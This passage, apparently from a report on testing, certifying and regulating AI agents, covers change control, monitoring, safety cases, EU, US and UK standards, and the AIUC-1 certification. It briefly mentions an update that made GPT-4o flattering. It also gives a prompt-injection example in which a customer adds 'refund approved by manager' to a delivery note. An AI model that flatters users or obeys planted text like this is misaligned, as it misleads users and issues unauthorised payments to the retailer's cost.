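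In one of these changes, Anthropic told the agent to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and the text between its actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Drops of that size are easy to miss. A tester needs about 2,300 separate tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score from 80% to 77%.

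Another change was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. A refund test could miss a bug like this because its simulated customers probably answer within seconds, while real ones often reply the next morning.

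Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also get a longer trial and a gradual release.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A company that retrains its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for approval, or put off improvements to avoid the wait.

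A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. Take an invented app that examines photographs of moles for signs of cancer:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make. It wants to retrain the app so that it works with two new phone cameras.
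2. It sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce each change. For each new camera, the retrained app must find at least 95% of melanomas in a fresh set of photographs.
3. It assesses the impact of the changes. Retraining for new cameras could make the app worse with old ones, so the manufacturer will repeat the original test too.

The agency reviews the plan along with the device. Afterwards the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. If the retrained app finds only 93% of melanomas, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover adding treatment recommendations, so the general rule applies and that change would very likely need a new submission.

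The main advantage is that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it sees the result. It's much harder to argue that 93% is good enough after promising 95%. The plan also makes the manufacturer think about side effects, such as the old cameras, while it still has time to test for them.

But a manufacturer can only list changes that it foresees and controls. Nobody would have listed Anthropic's routing fault. A plan that tested each change separately could also have approved the GPT-4o update, since the harm seems to have come from the combination of changes. The problem is worse for a device built on another company's general-purpose model. In October 2026, the FDA was still asking for views on how to regulate generative-AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing a device's risk by how independently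 it acts and how much an incorrect output would matter.

The retailer has no regulator to approve its vendor's plans for changing the agent, but it could write such a plan into the contract. The contract might let the vendor reword the agent's instructions if the new version passes an agreed test, require 30 days' notice of a new model, and forbid any change to the agent's permissions without the retailer's signature.

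### Britain's plan for monitoring after release

Britain is moving towards checking medical AI throughout its life. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent National Commission in 2025, which heard from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the Commission's recommendations, published on September 10, 2026. The Commission wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use instead of a single approval. New models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once they have shown that they work safely. The public would be able to look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents.

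HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes proposals for more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report that a device is getting worse. Manufacturers that broke the law could be fined. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would state which risk controls each side had to maintain, so that frontline staff weren't left with all the responsibility after installation.

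The Commission also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance, as the FDA does. MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that the commissioners agreed in March on the need to consider how monitoring could form part of change control plans. In the mole example, the plan tests the retrained app only on a set of photographs, so monitoring could fill a gap by showing whether the app misses melanomas in clinics.

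The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). They are still plans, so there are no results to judge yet. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, says the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. That seems right, because a hospital has to find out what happened to each patient before anyone can tell whether the AI was wrong.

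### Safety cases that can withdraw a claim

Monitoring is more useful if someone has decided in advance what will change after a bad reading. In a continuously updated safety case, sometimes called a "living" safety case, each claim stays linked to its evidence and lapses when the evidence no longer supports it.

*AssuranceOps*, by the assurance company DNV, describes one way to do this. The developer returns to the case whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives, and works out which claims are affected and which evidence it can reuse. DNV's example is a ship that uses AI to spot obstacles. The claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog depends partly on the vision model working in poor visibility. If the cameras wear out or the ship visits a port with unfamiliar objects, the developer may need new evidence even if the software hasn't changed. DNV argues that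 dividing the case into modules avoids redoing all of it after every change, but reports no trial of the method.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes using software to keep the safety case up to date. Each safety claim becomes a record with six parts: the property, a description, the measure, its value, the evidence, and the conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact file that the developer tested, so a claim about one model can't be applied to another unnoticed. Rules then determine what happens to a claim when developers change or combine components. For example, a yes-or-no check might find no personal information in a dataset. Once developers train a model on that dataset, the record has to give a score instead, for how well the model resists revealing its training data.

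Zhao presented a prototype and one case study, on a system that looks up documents before answering. The software blocked deployments that broke a safety policy set in advance. This shows that software can enforce rules about evidence, but not that the rules catch the right faults. Under one suggested rule, when two models vote on an answer, the pair gets the lower of their robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but the GPT-4o update shows that a combination can be worse than any of its parts. Checking the model file's fingerprint would also have missed Anthropic's server faults, because the file stayed the same.

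The refund vendor could let live results withdraw a claim without any of this software. Its safety case says that wrongful refunds make up less than 0.4% of requests. Suppose employees re-examine 100 random decisions a day, or 700 a week, and everybody agrees to suspend the claim if they find seven or more wrongful refunds in a week. The chance of that depends on the true rate:

| True rate of wrongful refunds | Expected in 700 decisions | Chance of suspending the claim that week |
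|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in the vendor's test | 1.4 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.4%, the limit | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.8% | 5.6 | 33% |
| 2% | 14 | 99% |

The rule almost never raises a false alarm and nearly always catches a tenfold rise within a week, but it would often take several weeks to catch a rate of twice the limit. A lower threshold would catch problems faster but would also interrupt the agent more often when nothing is wrong, so the retailer has to decide whether late detection or needless interruption is worse.

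### What a model upgrade invalidates

Suppose the supplier will retire the refund agent's model in 60 days and the vendor wants to move to its successor. Some of the evidence survives this and some doesn't:

| Evidence | After the upgrade | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report | Still valid, because they cover how the vendor manages changes | Ask for the records of this change |
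| Tests of the $200 limit and the $400,000 daily cap | Still valid, because the payment software is the same | Repeat them anyway, since they take minutes |
| 3,000 test conversations | The requests are reusable but the results aren't | Rerun them |
| Attack tests | The results describe the old model | Rerun them and add attacks aimed at the new one |
| Live error rates | They describe the old model | Keep them for comparison |
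| Employees' scores at catching planted errors | Doubtful, because the new model may make different errors | Plant some of the new kind |

The claim that at most $400,000 can leave in a day still holds. The vendor has to suspend the claim that mistakes on honest requests cost less than $60,000 a month, along with the top claim that depends on it and the claim about wrongful refusals. Until the new results are in, the old model should handle live requests, because the evidence for it still applies.

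Testing the new model needn't start from nothing. The retailer could replay 10,000 of last month's requests through both models and compare their first decisions. Suppose they disagree on 150. An employee can read those in five hours, at two minutes each, and finds that only the new model was wrong in 60 cases and only the old one in 90. If audits suggest that the old model made about 200 errors in the 10,000, then:

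new errors = 200 + 60 − 90 = 170

The old evidence still counts where the two models made the same decision, because a decision that was right for one is right for the other. The new model is probably better, since a split as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good. The vendor should also run the old model twice on the same requests, since models often give different answers to the same request. If those two runs differ on 100 requests, many of the 150 disagreements between the old and new models may have nothing to do with the upgrade.

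The retailer should still read the 60 new errors closely. If 50 of them involve gift cards, it can send gift-card requests to employees and use the new model for everything else. The comparison covers only the first decision in each conversation, so the vendor still needs to test later decisions with its simulated customers and then run the usual 100-request trial.

This shortcut doesn't work for rare failures such as sending one customer's address to another. The two models will word nearly every reply differently, so 30,000 clean replies from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. It would be better to give the agent access only to the record of the customer it is talking to, because that restriction stays in place whenever the model is upgraded.

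### What retesting is worth

Marking 3,000 conversations takes 100 hours, or $2,000 at $20 an hour. A vendor that changes its agent every week won't want to pay that each time. On money alone, a retest is worthwhile if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

A test is worth running after a change if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the change introduced a fault, *d* is the chance that the test detects it, *L* is the loss before somebody would otherwise notice, and *C* is the cost of the test. Suppose one change in 20 causes a retailer to pay 200 extra wrongful refunds a day at $50 each, and the test catches 80% of such faults. If the retailer audits 100 decisions a day, it would take about a week to notice the fault and would lose $70,000. The test saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $70,000, or $2,800, which is more than it costs.

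Closer monitoring reduces the value of a full retest. If employees audit 700 decisions a day for two days after each change, the extra work costs $800 and they will probably notice the fault on the first day. The loss falls to about $10,000, and a retest would then save only $400. For common errors that the retailer can reverse, it makes sense to run cheap automated tests on every change, monitor closely for two days, and run the full retest only for new models and new tools.

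That calculation counts only the retailer's money, so it leaves out the loss to a customer who gets a wrongful refusal on the first day. It also doesn't suit irreversible failures, which the retailer should test for before release even when the result is against it. And vendors are bad at guessing *p*. Anthropic thought it was safe to ask for shorter answers, and OpenAI expected the update that made its model flattering to be fairly subtle.

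Refusing updates would spare the retailer most retesting, but it would also prevent the vendor from fixing known faults. The National Commission treats regular updating as part of keeping a model safe. Evidence about an agent also goes out of date as fraudsters learn what works and customers make different requests, so it makes sense for an Agent Reliability Profile to expire after a month even if nobody has changed the agent.

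## Who should write the standards, and can they arrive in time?

An agent that changes every few weeks is hard to test and even harder to write a standard for. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, and the first of them gained legal force in October 2026. AIUC launched its private standard for agents in 2025 and already sells certificates and insurance based on it.

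People who favour public standards argue that a public committee can include the people a product affects as well as the companies that sell it, and that a government can give the result legal force. They add that the owner of a private scheme answers mainly to its investors and customers. People who favour private schemes reply that a standard protects nobody until it is finished, and that a company with customers waiting can cover a new risk within months.

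The retailer wants someone to set a limit on wrongful refunds and refusals, but very few of these efforts try to set a required level of performance.

### Who assesses high-risk AI in Europe

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so suppose its vendor also sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Once the rules apply, the vendor will need a conformity assessment before it can sell a new tool of this kind in the EU. Article 43 of the Act, which Springlex and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduce, determines who carries it out:

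| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A tool that ranks job applicants, and most other listed uses | The vendor |
| A biometric system whose maker fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| A biometric system whose maker didn't | A notified body |
| AI in a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever that law requires |

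A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved for this work. The vendor of the hiring tool checks its own quality system and technical documents and declares that the tool complies, so it doesn't need a notified body.

The practical reasons for this are that outside assessors are scarce and that authorities can still investigate a product after release. But when New York let employers decide whether its hiring law covered their software, researchers couldn't tell which of the employers that disclosed nothing had broken the law.

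European vendors have a similar choice, because a system in a listed area isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified the paperwork for vendors that claim this exemption. They must still write down their reasoning before release and show it to authorities on request. They must also register the system in an EU database, a starting point that New York's researchers lacked.

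The amended Act also clarifies that high-risk AI inside a regulated product doesn't automatically need assessment by a notified body, which is an outside assessor. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own safety law allows it. Where the law does require a notified body, that body must be competent in the type of AI concerned, and the Omnibus calls for a list of codes that will limit each body to the types it is competent to assess.

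For 18 months after the Omnibus took effect, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for those products begin. By then these bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act, so Europe could run short of assessors as well as standards.

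### How a European standard gets legal force

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards turn them into technical detail. Vendors don't have to use these standards, but if they follow one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that their product meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority that disagrees has to prove that the product doesn't meet them.

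Calling these standards "public" is a slight simplification, because two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. The Commission decides what to ask for, and the organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. The committee's experts come from industry, civil society and universities. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but don't draft. When the committee has finished, the Commission reviews the standard and decides whether to give it legal force by citing it.

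The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on AI standards. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes two of the measures. A draft approved in the vote at the public comment stage could be published without the usual formal vote, and small groups of experts already active on the committee would finish some of the drafts.

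Both measures save time but reduce outsiders' influence. Without a formal vote, national bodies lose their last chance to reject changes made in response to comments. Small drafting groups suit experts whose employers pay them to attend every meeting, and those employers are more likely to be large companies than charities.

AI Standards Hub says the committee has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the field has seen. An outsider can't learn from that description who wrote a particular clause or what the committee rejected. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the process was. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency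 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable on October 14, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

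It changes less for a vendor that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since both are management-system standards and much of the paperwork will overlap. The October 2025 draft, prEN 18286, has an annex that matches its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001's. But the Commission decided it couldn't adopt the international standard as it stands, because its goals and definitions don't match the quality system the AI Act requires.

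Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company manages risks to objectives that it largely sets for itself. In the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), quality means complying with everything the AI Act requires of providers. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool thinks detailed logs aren't worth the expense. It could omit them under ISO/IEC 42001 if it could justify doing so. But under EN 18286 it has to start from the legal requirements, and the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs regardless of cost.

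The draft also covers duties that come from product law, such as reporting serious incidents to authorities and monitoring products after release. Its clauses on changes to AI systems and on the supply chain matter to a vendor that builds on somebody else's language model. An annex describes how to consult the people whose fundamental rights the system could affect. For the hiring tool, the vendor might talk to older applicants or people with disabilities before deciding what to test.

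EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, mainly Article 17 of the Act. A vendor that followed it would still have to prove separately that its tool is accurate and its data suitable. The draft requires vendors to verify and validate their systems, but its clauses cover processes and don't set a required level of performance. One vendor's tool could wrongly reject 2% of good applicants and another's 20%, and both vendors could comply as long as each had met its own documented targets and could defend them under the rest of the Act.

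The standards on accuracy and robustness could come closer to setting such a level. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number, and a committee would struggle to choose one that suited both hiring tools and border controls. It's more likely to agree on how vendors should measure accuracy. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, lists a draft on "evaluation methods" for computer vision among the committee's unfinished work. In July 2026 it also listed the drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment.

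### The new European timetable

The rules for high-risk AI were supposed to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the standards were late. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives July 24, 2026, as its publication date and July 27 as the day it entered into force. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act began to apply |
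| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |

These dates don't depend on the standards being ready. As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act. It went out for public comment in October 2025 and gained legal force a year later. If another draft went out for comment in December 2026 and took as long, it would gain legal force just as the rules for hiring tools began, leaving vendors no time to build their products around it. Drafts already further along could gain legal force sooner, but a delay of a few months would use up most of the extra time.

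A vendor can comply without harmonised standards by making its own case that it meets each requirement. That is more expensive and less certain, which will hurt small vendors most. It also makes the vendor explain why its evidence is good enough, much as a safety case would.

If standards were late, more biometric systems would need outside assessment. A maker can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitutes called common specifications, to the product requirements. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements, so if no other standard or common specification arrived by December 2027, the maker would have to go to a notified body.

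The Omnibus also keeps a grace period for products already on sale. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before the rules begin, it can keep selling that type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that might count as significant. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether moving to a new language model counts, since vendors can't always keep the old one.

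Standards for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent, are further behind. The Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### The United States leaves more to the companies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that companies can't be certified against the framework directly. NIST's 2025 draft Cyber AI Profile, which covers the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, is also risk-management guidance. Neither document sets a required level of performance, so the refund vendor could follow both closely and still sell an agent that gets one request in five wrong.

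Bank regulators have long expected banks to manage "model risk", the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or somebody misuses it, but their April 2026 guidance on it left out generative and agentic AI. A bank that let an agent issue refunds would find no required error rate in that guidance and no procedure for testing the agent. Its other duties, such as those to its customers, would still apply. The Agent Reliability Profile could help fill the gap, but it is a private working draft.

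The dispute in Congress is about who may evaluate the most powerful models. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

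Licensing evaluators would let the government exclude those who are incompetent or too close to the developers. Without it, a developer could hire whichever evaluator scrutinizes its models least. But few people know how to evaluate these models, and an agency could easily take a year to write a licensing exam, by which time evaluators might have stopped using the methods it tests.

Gujarat's pollution auditors are a warning to both sides. The threat of losing their licences didn't keep them honest. Their reports improved only under a system that also changed who chose and paid them and added rechecks. A bill that licensed evaluators but let developers choose them, without anyone rechecking their work, might not achieve much. A bill with neither licences nor rechecks would depend heavily on the evaluators' reputations.

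The bill's test for blocking a model concerns catastrophes, so it wouldn't give a retailer any minimum standard for ordinary mistakes.

### Britain builds an assurance industry

Britain has concentrated on the firms that assess AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent third-party firms are still a fairly small part of the market.

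The roadmap presents assurance both as a way to check AI and as an industry that Britain could lead. Those aims can conflict, because an industry grows by selling more assessments, and vendors will buy more if they are easy to pass. The roadmap recognises that quality is a problem and discusses ways to support it, but it doesn't set a required level of performance for any product. The government that published it has since left office, so its successor will decide how much of the roadmap to keep.

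In June 2026 the UK government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. These aims cover a whole market and are too broad for a retailer to use to pass or fail an AI agent.

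BSI, the national standards body, is closer to the products because it also sells certification. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI's October 2026 schemes cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management. The language-model scheme is closest to what the retailer wants. But a scheme can assess performance without requiring a particular score, so the retailer should ask BSI what the pass mark is, who set it, and whether anyone has failed.

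British vendors will also have to deal with the European standards. Britain still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members must adopt European standards unchanged as national standards. EN 18286 therefore becomes a British standard, although it gives no presumption of conformity under British law. A British vendor that sells hiring software in the EU will probably care more about that standard than about the roadmap.

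### What AIUC-1 offers now

AIUC-1 is a private attempt to do for AI agents what SOC 2 did for security controls. Its 50 or so requirements fall into six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A customer could try this on the refund agent by adding "refund approved by manager" to a delivery note.

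An audit firm examines the vendor once a year, while AIUC tests the agent and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Schellman was the first audit firm AIUC accredited. BSI now does audits too. According to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI's part covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

An audit combined with repeated attack tests gives the retailer more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would. But AIUC-1 mainly requires the vendor to have certain controls and submit to tests. It doesn't set a maximum rate of wrongful refunds, so a certified agent could still make 200 mistakes a day.

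Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, thinks buyers should treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but read it carefully. His first concern is scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and in what setting. The refund vendor could certify a version that only looks up orders and then sell the retailer one that also pays refunds, and both would have the same name on the trust page. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

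He also worries that vendors choose their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he thinks promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged SOC 2's credibility (the allegations against Delve are an extreme version of this). Some safety and society requirements depend on judgment, and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone, so a lenient auditor could do the most harm there.

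Zeltser considers AIUC's position the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, by contrast, answer to outside accreditation bodies. BSI holds three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 and mentions them when advertising its AIUC-1 audits, but they don't cover AIUC-1. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

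AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified went wrong. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from a careless vendor that has a 10% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. If AIUC bore the whole loss, it would expect to pay $200,000 a year and would do better to refuse the certificate. If other insurers bore 90% of the loss, AIUC would expect to pay only $20,000 a year and would still make money by certifying the vendor. The other insurers would then have a reason to check AIUC's work, though they might lack the expertise.

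The reply is stronger on auditor choice than on scope. An insurer that loses money because of a lenient auditor can stop accrediting that auditor. But if the policy covers only the certified version of the agent, AIUC loses no money by keeping the scope narrow, because it pays nothing when a different version fails.

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the body that governs SOC 2. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The institute's involvement could answer part of Zeltser's criticism, because AIUC would no longer rely only on its own authority. It wouldn't by itself let buyers choose the auditor, since companies seeking SOC 2 reports also choose their own accountants. A review of business risk also may not include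 a required level of performance, so the retailer would have to check the criteria for one.

### Who should set the pass mark?

A single pass mark for all refund agents would probably be a mistake. If an agent wrongly refunds 2% of 10,000 daily requests, a shop whose average order is $20 loses $4,000 a day, while one whose average order is $180 loses $36,000. The first shop might accept that loss to save on staff, but the second almost certainly wouldn't. A committee that set one pass mark for both would make it too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

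A standard could still specify how to measure the error rate. It could require testing on a random sample of real requests, and a report that gives the number of tests, the version of the agent tested, and separate figures for wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals. Each retailer would then set its own limit and could compare vendors on the same terms. Such a standard would also go out of date more slowly than a list of attacks, because the arithmetic of sampling doesn't change when a new model comes out.

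Retailers can't be left to set every limit, though, because wrongful refusals harm customers rather than retailers or their insurers. Those customers don't buy certificates, so a private scheme has little reason to consult them. A public committee can at least give consumer groups a seat.

The private and public schemes could therefore divide the work. AIUC or BSI could fairly quickly publish a method for measuring both kinds of error, test it on real agents and correct it every few months. A public body could later adopt whichever method worked and set a maximum for wrongful refusals. The retailer can act before either of them by putting its own measurement method and both limits in the contract, and can ask a consumer group to comment on the refusal limit before signing.
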